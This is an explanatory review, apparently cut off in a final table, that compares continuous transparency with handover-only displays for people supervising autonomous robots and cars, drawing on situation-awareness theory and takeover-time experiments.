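# Showing a robot's state continuously or only at the moment of handover

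## What are the two designs, and what is each meant to do?

Robots increasingly do routine work with nobody at the controls, such as making deliveries on campuses and in hospitals, or stocking and sorting goods in warehouses. Most still have a supervisor, who is responsible for one or more robots and steps in when a robot cannot finish its job. The supervisor often sits in another building and knows only what a screen shows, so the screen's designer has to decide what to show while nothing is wrong. One design, continuous transparency, always shows the robot's state, reasons or confidence, while the other, handover-only information, shows that detail only when the robot needs a person. Both are in use. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a study of where robot operators look, describes remote operators who either monitor camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts about exceptions.

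### A failing grasp

Suppose a mobile manipulator, a wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper, is restocking a hospital trolley. It has to lift a wet glass bottle from a shelf and carry it across a storeroom. The screen resembles the one Zhou and colleagues built, with views from the ceiling, the robot's head and its gripper. Their software also labels the robot's activity in layers, from the overall goal down to whether the gripper is open or closed. The timings and percentages below are illustrative.

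| Second | What happens | Screen under continuous transparency | Screen under handover-only information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gripper closes on the bottle | Three camera views; goal "restock trolley", action "grab bottle"; chance of success 95% | The robot's name on a grey tile |
| 4 | The arm lifts, the bottle slips a few millimetres, the software tightens the grip | Force gauge rises; reason "slippery surface"; chance of success 85% | No change |
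| 9 | The bottle slips again and the grip tightens again | Force gauge near its limit; chance of success 60% | No change |
| 14 | The software slows the arm to reduce shaking | Reason "protecting grip"; chance of success 40% | No change |
| 18 | Grip force reaches its limit | An alarm sounds; the display stays as it was | An alarm sounds; camera views, gauge, reason and a short history open at once |
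| 26 | The bottle falls, unless someone has set it down | The fall, on camera | The fall, on camera |

The alarm at second 18 is a takeover request, a signal for a person to take control from a machine. The process that follows is the takeover, or the "handover" when described from the machine's side. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the person must be in control, which is eight seconds here.

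The two screens can be identical from second 18 onward, but they differ in the fourteen seconds before that. A supervisor with the permanent display could have noticed the first slip at second 4 and, by second 9, told the robot to put the bottle back on the shelf, avoiding the emergency. Her colleague with the grey tile had those fourteen seconds free for another robot, but now has eight seconds to find out what has gone wrong and respond.

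In a case that differs by one detail, the gripper has caught only the bottle's loose cap, but the force sensor registers a firm hold. The software has no reason to raise an alarm, so the request never comes. This is a silent failure, which the machine does not detect and so does not announce. The grey tile stays grey, but anyone who happens to look at the permanent camera view can see the bottle hanging askew.

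### What the supervisor has to know

The first supervisor may already have situation awareness, while the second must build it in a hurry. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, the standard account, describes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what matters in a scene, understanding what it means as a whole, and projecting what will happen next. In the storeroom, perception is seeing that the bottle sits lower in the gripper than it did. Understanding is realising that the software has almost run out of remedies, because the force is close to its limit. Projection is expecting the bottle to fall before the robot reaches the trolley.

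A person is out of the loop when she neither controls the machine nor follows what it does. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found no consensus on what the phrase means, and based their own definition on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how much she monitors the situation. The supervisor of an autonomous robot has given up physical control from the start, so only monitoring keeps her in the loop. According to Endsley, people who are out of the loop have trouble detecting that a system has failed, and then working out what state it is in.

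The most widely used scheme for the display itself is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues set out for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They used Endsley's levels to work out what a machine would have to show. Level 1 is its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the projected outcome, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display along these lines for a robotic mule that carries a squad's supplies. Level 1 includes the mule's location and remaining resources. Level 2 includes the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. Level 3 includes its projected resource use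 and arrival time.

Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone short of time, who may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasons. That matters for a supervisor with eight seconds. The model also doesn't specify timing, so a designer can put all three levels on a permanent display or save them for the takeover request.

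*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) points out that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. In the remote control of a robot arm, the operator stops noticing a transparent interface, so that she seems to handle the bottle directly. In supervision, a transparent interface draws attention to the machine by showing what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The choice between the two designs concerns this second meaning, although a supervisor who takes over the arm will suddenly want the first.

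### The case for keeping the robot's state visible

The argument for continuous transparency comes largely from aviation. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, incident reports and conversations with pilots, who described cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent", meaning that it could act on its own but sometimes gave little feedback about what it was doing. Pilots typically asked what the system was doing, what it would do next and how they had got into this mode. Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through a target altitude, and seldom from the displays meant to show the automation's state. By then they might have little time left to recover.

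One of Woods and Sarter's examples has the same structure as the slipping bottle. Ice or engine trouble leaves an aircraft with more lift on one side than the other, and the automation hides the problem by correcting for it without alerting the crew. The crew learns of it only when the automation nears the limit of its authority, so the pilots take over late and unprepared, in what they call a "bumpy transfer of control". A human copilot would have mentioned the growing effort. Bainbridge had made the same point about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where automatic control can hide a failure until the trend is beyond control.

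Bainbridge also explains why a good summary at the moment of handover may not be enough. An experienced operator has predictions and partly made decisions about the process in mind, and these take time to form. Plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take control, to get a feel for the process, so eight seconds with a well-designed panel is a poor substitute. The person may also not intervene at all. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants whose supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. Because the supervisors were unsure how their actions would interfere with the system's corrections, they often let anomalies escalate.

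How much of this applies to robots depends on whether the robot can stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to shut down. If a delivery robot can halt safely on an empty pavement, its supervisor can take as long as she likes to catch up. An aircraft can't stop in flight while its pilot catches up, and freezing the robot arm wouldn't help because the bottle would keep slipping.

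Woods and Sarter asked for feedback that escalates in stages as the automation gets into difficulty, which is a mixture of the two designs. They warned that constant commentary, such as a sound that plays whenever the automation adjusts the aircraft's trim, gives too much information, and that a simple threshold alarm tends to come too early or too late.

### The case for calling people only when needed

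The opposing argument predates computers. In 1911 Frederick Taylor, the American theorist of factory management, recommended that managers see only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked the exceptions. Dekker and Woods follow this idea from Taylor to Earl Wiener, a specialist in cockpit automation, who advised in 1988 that managers be left alone while things go to plan: "Don't clutter their world with reports, warnings, and messages of normal conditions." His advice fits a person supervising a robot exactly. Computers took over the job of Taylor's assistant, flagging what deserved attention.

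The principle rests on a claim about human attention, and Bainbridge also provides the other side's best argument here. Citing vigilance research going back to 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for unlikely faults. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, put the onset of decline at 5 to 15 minutes across several occupations, and regard watching automation for rare failures as perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention. They allow that laboratory findings do not always transfer to workplaces and that experienced operators can partly compensate. But more reliable robots are harder to monitor because they fail so rarely, and on this view supervisors would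 stop noticing a permanent display.

A working example of this idea is the "dark cockpit", in which lights on the overhead systems panel come on only where the crew has to act. Airbus' *A330neo cockpit* (2021) describes it as a standard feature of the company's airliners. The rule applies to that panel and not to the flight displays in front of the pilots, so it is a precedent for not showing normal conditions on one part of the workplace, but it is not evidence that pilots could do without the flight displays.

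Dekker and Woods studied a plan to turn air traffic controllers into managers of exceptions, and doubted that a machine could reliably identify the exceptions. They define an anomaly as a deviation in the process, and an exception as a judgement that whoever is handling the deviation will not cope. A slipping bottle is an anomaly that becomes an exception when the robot is failing to correct the slip, and a threshold on grip force only approximates that judgement. People who step in early have little evidence to justify it, but if they wait, they take control of a situation that is already deteriorating. Bainbridge also asks who notices when the alarm system is not working, and in the case of the loose bottle cap, nobody can if the robot shows its state only at handover.

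### Timing, amount and attention

Arguments about the two designs often confuse when information appears with how much of it is shown, though a designer can vary these separately. Information can be present all along, arrive with the takeover request, or appear when the supervisor asks for it, which is called on-demand transparency. A permanent display can consist of a single percentage, while one that opens at handover can hold three camera views and a minute of history. If an experiment compares a detailed permanent display with only a warning tone, a difference between its groups could come from either the timing or the amount of information.

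The amount of information on a display matters because the supervisor has to read each item. Chen and colleagues expect mental workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task uses, to rise as a display shows more. Van de Merwe and colleagues agree that this could happen, but they also consider that a supervisor who can read the robot's reasons on the screen no longer has to work them out. In their view, the effect may therefore depend more on layout than on display density, the number of separate items shown at once.

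The permanent display can warn a supervisor only if she is taking it in. Woods and Sarter distinguish the presence of data from what they call observability, which concerns the mental work of getting meaning out of the data, and they would judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. An attention lapse, a period in which the supervisor is not taking in the display, can happen even with her eyes on the screen. Bainbridge mentions the classic remedy of making operators log their readings, but notes that people can write down figures without noticing what they are. The permanent display in the storeroom therefore gives at most fourteen seconds of warning, and a supervisor who looks up at second 16 gets only two.

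### Measuring what the supervisor understood

The most direct test of situation awareness is the freeze probe, in which an experimenter pauses the task without warning, blanks the screen and asks about the scene. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). At second 12 in the storeroom, the experimenter might ask where the bottle sits in the gripper, why the grip has tightened and whether the robot will reach the trolley. Each question targets one level of situation awareness, so the method can show that a display improved people's perception but not their predictions. Its drawbacks are that it interrupts the task artificially and relies partly on memory.

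Kaber, in *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, questioned people while they supervised a simulated drone, without pausing the task. Some questions were about the flight, such as the current ground speed. Another was about how many "Delete" options a menu offered, which tests knowledge of the software more than of the situation. Because the screen stayed on, a correct answer may also show only that the person knew where to look it up.

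Self-ratings, in which people judge afterwards how well they followed events, are easy to collect and do not interrupt the task, but people cannot account for mistakes they never noticed. Eye tracking requires no questions. Zhou and colleagues used it to record which of six camera views a person was watching. They note that gaze data alone do not show why someone's eyes moved, so they had people replay their own gaze shifts and explain them. Even if a person can explain why they looked at the gripper view, that does not establish that they understood what was happening there.

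Takeover time, usually the interval between the request and the person's first control action, is easy to record, but a short time doesn't prove that the person understood the situation. Bainbridge observes that an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimum information. One supervisor might seize the arm within two seconds and hurry it towards the trolley, unaware that the bottle is slipping, and drop the bottle at once. Another might have a worse takeover time after spending five seconds reading the screen, but then lower the bottle onto the shelf with a second to spare. Even a supervisor who understands the failure completely may fumble the arm, because manual skills fade without practice.

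## How well can a person take over with information given only at handover?

People can usually act within a few seconds of an alarm, even if they knew nothing beforehand, but there is little evidence that they understand the situation by then. Most of the experiments used simulated cars, where a driver who looks up from a game can see the road, whereas a supervisor in another building has to open a camera view first.

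### From the alarm to the first command

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) knew of no published account of how a remote operator takes over an automated vehicle, so for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* they asked nine teleoperation experts to lay out the process step by step. Five described remote driving, in which the operator steers the vehicle, and four remote assistance, in which the operator only guides it, for example by clicking points on the road for it to drive through.

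Both groups described much the same start. The vehicle drives itself while the operator waits or monitors the rest of the fleet. (One expert thought remote operation would pay only if operators used the waiting time.) When the software detects a problem, it alerts the operator and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. The operator notices the alert, connects to the vehicle and works out what is wrong. Once the vehicle is in a safe state, she takes control, decides what to do and sends commands. She then guides the vehicle back to a safe state, and the software checks whether the vehicle can drive itself again.

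In the storeroom, the supervisor with the grey tile has eight seconds to hear the alarm, look away from another robot, find the right window and find the bottle in one of three camera views. In that time she also has to realise that the gripper cannot squeeze any harder, choose between the shelf and the trolley, and move the arm. The operator in the experts' account has the same work to do, but her vehicle is standing still while she does it.

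The experts also rated how necessary 57 pieces of information would be at each stage, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). Their ratings suggest holding back much of the detail. The five who considered remote driving rated the camera video 0.8 on average for when the vehicle drives itself, and 2.0 from the start of the transition. They rated an explanation of the vehicle's behaviour highest during the transition (1.4) and much lower once the operator was driving (0.6). The four who considered remote assistance rated explanations only 0.5 at every stage. These ratings are the opinions of only a few people, and they concern a vehicle that stops before anyone takes over.

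Wolf and Diermeyer tested two versions of a remote assistance screen with 36 volunteers in an online mock-up. One showed all the information throughout, while the other showed a reduced set while the vehicle drove itself and added the rest when it needed help. With the reduced version, the median time to guide the vehicle past an obstacle fell from 62 to 41 seconds, and the average usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out of 100. But everyone used the full version first, then repeated the same scenario with the reduced one. Both screens also showed the same content once the volunteer was in control, so practice is a more likely reason for the faster times than the reduced display beforehand. The study did not test what the volunteers understood.

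### How long a takeover takes

The best figures on speed come from conditionally automated cars, whose drivers may read or watch videos until the car requests a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about them. It defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. It cites a 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases, in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most studies also find a long tail of slow drivers, so a time budget that suits the average person will be too short for many others.

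People take over more slowly in dense traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do needed 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds in every traffic condition. The evidence on age is mixed. Li and colleagues found that after reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups. Liang and colleagues count 23 influences on takeover time, and many of them are interrelated, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributes.

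Zhang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time generally led to slower but better takeovers. A fast first action may therefore only mean that the driver felt hurried.

In *Rolling out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, an experiment by Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues, drivers were playing Angry Birds on a tablet when the seat vibrated to request a takeover. When it was safe to overtake, they looked at the windscreen a median of 1.4 seconds after the request, began to steer after 2.0 seconds, and crossed into the next lane after 7.0 seconds. They must have worked out what to do within those seven seconds, but the three times don't show when.

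Researchers recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over, which suggests that much of the work comes after the first input. Liang and colleagues found that drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make that input. They subtracted the typical takeover time from each recommended budget and found that drivers had another 6.0 seconds to finish taking over. Experiments often use a budget of seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues reported in 2013 that drivers given seven seconds had low situation awareness. With a very long budget, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer.

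The storeroom's eight seconds are close to the sum of those two averages, but the supervisor may need longer than a driver. A driver knows how to drive and has the road in front of them, whereas the supervisor has to find the right screen and may not have moved a robot arm for weeks. Comparable figures for robots are scarce. In *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*, Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 publications from aviation, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control, looking for lessons for drone operators. They concluded that the literature is still small.

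### What the request should contain

A person who starts with no information has to learn from the request what they might have learned from fourteen seconds of watching. Stanton and colleagues tested how much the request can help, using 25 drivers in a simulator. The car was approaching a slow vehicle at 110 km/h, and the seat vibrated about 12 seconds before the car would have hit it. Faster traffic was coming up in the left lane, sometimes far enough back for the driver to pull out and sometimes so close that the driver had to brake and wait. Every driver tried the vibration alone and with three different graphics laid over the view of the road.

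| Added to the vibration | Correct when the driver had to brake | Correct when the driver could change lanes | Braked needlessly when the lane was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| A sphere around the slow vehicle | 78.7% | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| A green carpet on a free lane, or a red barrier beside an occupied one | 85.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| An arrow showing the right manoeuvre | 84.0% | 100% | 6.7% |

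None of the graphics made drivers look up or start steering sooner. The carpet and the arrow improved drivers' decisions, and when the lane was free they cut the median time to cross into it from 7.0 to 5.5 seconds. The sphere, which only marked the hazard, nearly tripled needless braking. Stanton and colleagues suggest that drivers found its meaning unclear or read it as a danger sign. Drivers also learned nothing new from it, since the instructions had already explained that every request meant a slow vehicle ahead. They still had to find out whether the next lane was free. A robot's supervisor may not know what kind of problem to expect, so a marker around the slipping bottle could be more useful to her than the sphere was to these drivers. She would still need to know that the grip is at its limit and that the shelf is within reach.

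Advice can also lead people to check less for themselves. Shi, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers’ takeover performance*, gave 30 students either a plain warning or one with red and green lines showing which side was safe to steer towards. The informative warning led to gentler manoeuvres, with a peak acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared against 5.7. It may also have saved time (2.46 seconds against 2.75), though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). But students spent 6.5% of the takeover looking in their mirrors with the informative warning, compared with 12.4% with the plain one.

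Looking in the mirrors less is efficient if the advice is right. The advice was always right in Stanton and colleagues' experiment, but drivers with the carpet or the arrow still pulled out in front of traffic in about 15% of the cases where they should have braked. A real robot often needs help because its software has misread the scene, and the same software will produce any advice in the request. A supervisor who has been following the robot might notice that the advice makes no sense, because they have more to compare it with than someone who opened the display three seconds ago.

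It is less clear whether a fuller request improves understanding as well as decisions. In *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*, Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues (2023) put 21 people in a virtual-reality car and had them count letters on the centre console until a takeover request arrived. On average, they responded in 2.03 seconds with an icon on the console, 1.74 seconds with a small overhead map of the free lanes on a head-up display, which puts information on the windscreen, and 1.60 seconds when the head-up display laid colours over the lanes themselves. The coloured lanes also left drivers a bigger margin before a collision.

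The view went black as soon as the person reacted, and they then answered questions about the situation (a freeze probe). Average scores were between 78% and 85% for every combination of picture and sound, with no significant difference between them. People who reacted faster had less time to look around before the blackout, so there may be a small benefit that the scores don't show. The score also included recognising which alerts the car had used, which has little to do with the road. Even so, people who react 0.4 seconds sooner with a display don't necessarily understand the situation better.

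A larger study found a gap between what people thought they knew and what they actually knew. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) showed 225 people an online video of an automated car approaching roadworks. Eleven seconds before the video ended, all but one group saw a takeover request with one of four levels of detail, from a bare instruction with a countdown to highlighted objects in the scene. Some versions added speech. Everyone then answered four factual questions about details such as the speed limit and the colour of the car ahead.

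Participants averaged 1.45 correct answers out of four. The group without a takeover request averaged 1.72, and the groups with one ranged from 1.12 to 1.84. None of the requests led to significantly better scores than having no request, but people who saw the most detailed visual version rated their own awareness well above the group without a request (22.5 against 16.0 on a standard questionnaire). People did pick up information that a request stated explicitly. In a group whose display included the speed limit, 64% remembered it, compared with 8% in a group whose display gave only the reason for the takeover. Colley and colleagues had asked everyone to follow the whole journey attentively, though, so even the people without a request had some knowledge of the situation before the handover. The result therefore gives more reason to distrust self-ratings than to avoid detailed requests.

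A car can also present a takeover request in steps. Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, followed the SAT model and divided the request into what (please take over), why (a breakdown ahead) and how (change lanes to the right). Twenty-one drivers watched videos in which the three parts appeared either together or at 0, 1.5 and 3 seconds. Drivers first looked at the stepped message after 0.60 seconds, compared with 1.21 for the message shown all at once, and fixated on it 3.2 times rather than 6.5. They also rated the car's intentions as slightly clearer with the stepped message, at 5.4 against 5.1 out of 7, though this gain appeared only with static graphics.

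Fewer glances may mean only that there was less to look at, as noted in the study. No participant had to take control, which is a serious gap because the recommended manoeuvre appeared three seconds after the request, while drivers in the takeover studies took an average of 2.7 seconds to act. If time is short, it may be better to show the action first and the reasons afterwards.

### Letting the machine decide when to call

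When information is given only at handover, the software determines when the supervisor looks. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) gives some idea of how closely people follow its prompts. In the study, 24 people monitored between three and nine videos of automated cars and decided when to call in a second operator. Each video had a status message, a timer that ran while the car stood still, and a coloured border that usually turned amber after a ten-second stop. In each session, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for one car's last event, expecting people to miss cars that needed help.

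Instead, people intervened more often without the alert, both for cars that needed help and for cars that did not. Bogg and Birrell think that the amber border reassured people because it suggested that the car had registered its own stop. Another possible reason is that the instructions had defined a green border as a moving car, so a border that stayed green around a stationary car would have looked like a fault. Also, the alert was left out only at the end of a session, when people may have behaved differently anyway.

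The status message mattered more than the border. People intervened 92% of the time when it included a request for help and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. This works well if the software correctly detects when it needs help, but people who follow requests this closely will rarely rescue a robot that fails without reporting it. Withholding detail also caused problems. People were more likely to step in the longer a car stood still, and more than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. Participants could not see the passengers' progress, and some asked for a camera inside the car.

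### Robots that can wait and robots that cannot

Giving information only at handover works only if the software detects the trouble and the robot can wait while somebody catches up. A small wheeled delivery robot can usually wait, because once it has braked it stays where it is without further control. It therefore hardly matters whether its supervisor takes over in two seconds or five.

Robotaxis can usually stop too, and Wolf and Diermeyer name Waymo among the companies that still rely on remote operators. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If one ride in a hundred led to a call for help, a rate chosen for illustration, operators would have to start with no prior knowledge of the car's situation about 500 times a day in that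 state alone. The need for remote help is unlikely to disappear soon, since *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep meeting situations they have no scripted response for.

Stopping can also cause harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A taxi that stops across the exit of a fire station gives its operator time to think, but it blocks the fire engines. Whether a stop is safe depends on where the robot is, and its software may be poor at judging that in the same unfamiliar situations that make it stop.

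A two-legged robot carrying a crate downstairs is much harder to stop safely. Its motors hold it upright, so cutting the power would make it fall, and freezing its joints mid-step might too. To reach a safe state, it has to finish the step, get to level ground and put the crate down, using abilities that may have just failed. If the only problem is a door it does not recognise, it can stand on the landing until its supervisor has read everything on the screen. If the crate is slipping out of its hands, the supervisor has almost no time to respond. An object dropped from one metre hits the floor in less than half a second, and Stanton and colleagues' drivers needed 1.4 seconds just to look up. A takeover request can't help with a failure that fast, so the robot has to recover by itself or alert its supervisor while the crate is still secure.

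## Does continuous information lead to better takeovers than a warning alone?

In driving simulators, people usually take over sooner if a display has been showing how well the car is driving itself than if they get only a warning. But in the two experiments that tested this most directly in self-driving cars, the display changed several seconds before the failure or the warning. Drivers may have taken over sooner because this change alerted them earlier, even if the display hadn't helped them understand the car any better before then.

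### Continuous feedback on cruise control

*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) provides the strongest support for continuous transparency. The study tested 48 drivers in a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed, or a set gap behind a slower vehicle. Its first experiment compared discrete warnings with continuous information on how close the system was to its operating limits. With continuous information, drivers relied on the cruise control more appropriately, understood it better, and responded proactively to its failures more often.

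In a second experiment, Seppelt and Lee compared visual, auditory and combined displays, and the combined display worked best. They concluded that cars should inform drivers how the automation is behaving in the current situation, not just alert them when it fails.

A decade before the article, Seppelt (2009) argued in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* for a display that relates the automation's behaviour to its limits, and assessed visual and auditory versions. Both works concern cruise control that manages only speed and distance. The driver still has to steer, and so is already watching the road when the cruise control has trouble. A robot's supervisor has much less reason to be watching, and is more like a driver whose car also steers itself.

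### A confidence bar and a trivia game

Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, tested such drivers at the University of Iowa. Sixty people aged 25 to 40 each spent about 40 minutes in a driving simulator. The car controlled both speed and steering for most of the drive, while the drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet to their right. They believed good scores would earn them an extra $15, but everyone received it.

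Gaspar and colleagues randomly assigned each driver to one of three displays. All three showed a green road icon on the instrument panel while the automation was on. For a takeover request, a red steering wheel replaced the icon and an audio warning sounded. Two displays added a bar showing the automation's confidence, meaning its current ability to keep the car in its lane. One of these also chimed when the bar dropped to its middle level.

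The drive included three kinds of event:

| Event | Warning only | Silent bar | Bar with chime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced failure (six times): the car loses the lane line and drifts onto the shoulder | Takeover request once the car has drifted | Bar turns yellow 5 seconds before the same request | Bar turns yellow and chimes 5 seconds before the same request |
| False alarm (four times): the car keeps its lane | No change | Bar turns yellow for 5 seconds, then green again | Bar turns yellow and chimes, then returns to green after 5 seconds |
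| Silent failure (twice): the car drifts just as far, without a request | No change | Bar stays full and green | Bar stays full and green |

After a takeover request, drivers with either bar looked up sooner than drivers with only the warning (p = 0.018 for the silent bar and p < 0.001 for the bar with the chime). The two bars did not differ significantly. Takeover time, which ended when the driver regained full manual control, was shorter with the chime bar than with only the warning (p = 0.009) or the silent bar (p = 0.003). Gaspar and colleagues say drivers took over faster with either bar than with the warning alone, but they report no separate test for the silent bar. They also show the times only in box plots, without stating the averages, so it is hard to say how many seconds faster drivers were with the bars.

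Drivers who got only the warning started steering sooner than those who also had a bar, but the difference was not significant. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that the warning-only drivers grabbed the wheel by instinct, while the others were better prepared. Drivers with a bar may also have lost time by looking at the instrument panel first. Both explanations are guesses, since the experiment did not test what drivers understood when they started to steer.

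The same experiment also shows why looking up sooner is a weak measure of success. In three of the six announced failures, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before the request. This made drivers look up sooner, but they then took longer to take over (p = 0.003). In the video recordings, several looked confused by the blank screen. When the tablet stayed on, some drivers finished their trivia question before they responded to the car.

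Drivers also took over before the request came on 25 occasions. These early takeovers are the clearest sign that a driver noticed the problem unprompted, but they were rare. Sixty drivers each faced six announced failures, so they stepped in early in about 7% of 360 cases. Gaspar and colleagues do not report how many early takeovers came from each group. Even if the three groups were the same size and all 25 came from drivers with a bar, those drivers would have stepped in early only about one time in ten.

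The group with only the warning reported more trust in the automation and more comfort with it. Gaspar and colleagues think that the trust of the drivers with a bar may have been better calibrated, meaning closer to how reliable the imperfect system was. That is plausible, but only the drivers with a bar experienced the four false alarms. The bar dropped ten times and they needed to take over after six of those drops, which could have lowered their trust in the car or in the bar.

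### Failures that the bar did not show

The silent failures produced the worst results. Only one of the 60 drivers took control in time on both occasions. If the driver did not intervene, the simulator jerked the car back into its lane, and in 63 of the 120 silent failures the driver looked up only after the jerk. Drivers did not realize how poorly they had done. When asked how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, they answered 3.88 on average, on a scale from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely).

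The bar could not have helped, because Gaspar and colleagues kept it full and green to imitate software that does not detect its own failure. A driver who checked it would have felt reassured just as the car was leaving its lane. Any display that shows only the machine's estimate of its own performance has this weakness. In the storeroom, the robot that gripped only the loose cap would still show a 95% chance of success, and only the camera view, which does not depend on the robot's estimate, would reveal the mistake.

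However, an independent view helps only if someone looks at it. The Iowa drivers could have looked through the windscreen and seen the car drifting towards the shoulder, but they had been given a reason to watch the tablet. The silent failures are therefore strong evidence against relying on a confidence bar alone. They are weaker evidence of what a supervisor would notice on a permanent camera view if watching it were her main job.

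### Better awareness or an earlier warning?

The Iowa experiment compared a permanent status bar with a warning, but for most of the drive the bar gave drivers very little extra information. It stayed full and green unless something was about to happen, and the other group also had a green icon showing that the automation was on. The bar turned yellow ten times, for five seconds each, in a 40-minute drive. When a failure was announced, the yellow bar gave drivers five more seconds to react than the warning alone did. Extra time usually improves takeovers whatever the display, so the comparison cannot show that steady awareness made the difference.

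The results for the chime fit the simpler explanation. Both bars showed the same information throughout, but the one that made a sound when confidence dropped led to faster takeovers. If the benefit came from showing the bar continuously, the silent version should have done nearly as well. However, drivers may have been too busy with the trivia to look at the silent bar, in which case it could not have built awareness. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, a journal article on what appears to be the same experiment, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) concluded only that the bar with sound "may improve" takeovers compared with the silent bar or no feedback.

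An older experiment suggests that a brief early warning can help drivers considerably. *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto (Hopkins, 2019), describes a 2013 study by Beller and colleagues in which a puzzled cartoon face appeared on the dashboard three seconds before the car met a situation its automation was uncertain about. Only some of these situations required the driver to act. With the face, the minimum time to collision increased by 1.1 seconds on average, and drivers had better situation awareness and better understood that the automation could fail. The study compared the face with no such display, so it doesn't show whether a permanent display would have helped more.

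To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a group that gets only a warning, at the moment when the other group's bar starts to fall. Both groups would then have the same amount of notice, and both should hear the same sound and have the same number of false alarms. The bar would also have to vary with the road during normal driving, so that drivers could learn something from it before the trouble began. If drivers with the bar still took over better, the information they got before the bar fell must have helped. If the groups did equally well, a designer could get the same benefit from an early alert and leave the screen empty the rest of the time.

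Takeover times alone would not show whether the drivers with the bar had understood more. The experimenter could also use a freeze probe shortly before the bar falls, asking how well the car can detect the lane markings and whether it is likely to need help soon. Drivers who had been following the bar should answer better than drivers who had seen only a green icon.

### A reliability display that counts down

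Hopkins ran her own comparison with 36 drivers aged 25 to 30, none of whom had used adaptive cruise control or automatic lane keeping before. In each drive of about six minutes, the simulated car followed another vehicle and the driver could play a word-matching game on a tablet. Everyone drove with and without a display. For 19 drivers, the display was a takeover request, made up of an icon and a two-second beep, that came six seconds before the automation failed. The other 17 had a permanent column of seven boxes showing the automation's reliability. The displayed level fell to 5 at 26 seconds before the failure, 4 at 20 seconds and 3 at 14 seconds. At six seconds it passed a red threshold and the same beep sounded.

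The car failed in two ways. At a junction, it followed the edge of the road into a turning lane instead of going straight. Hopkins called this failure predictable because she had taught the drivers about this limitation and they could see the junction coming. The unpredictable failure was a sudden swerve to the right on a straight road. Hopkins timed takeovers from the moment of failure, but the times below are recalculated from the beep.

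| | Takeover request | Reliability display |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel before the failure, at the junction | 95% | 100% |
| Hands on the wheel before the failure, on the straight road | 100% | 94% |
| In control before the failure, at the junction | 37% | 94% |
| In control before the failure, on the straight road | 41% | 82% |
| Average time from beep to takeover, at the junction | 5.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
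| Average time from beep to takeover, on the straight road | 5.4 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

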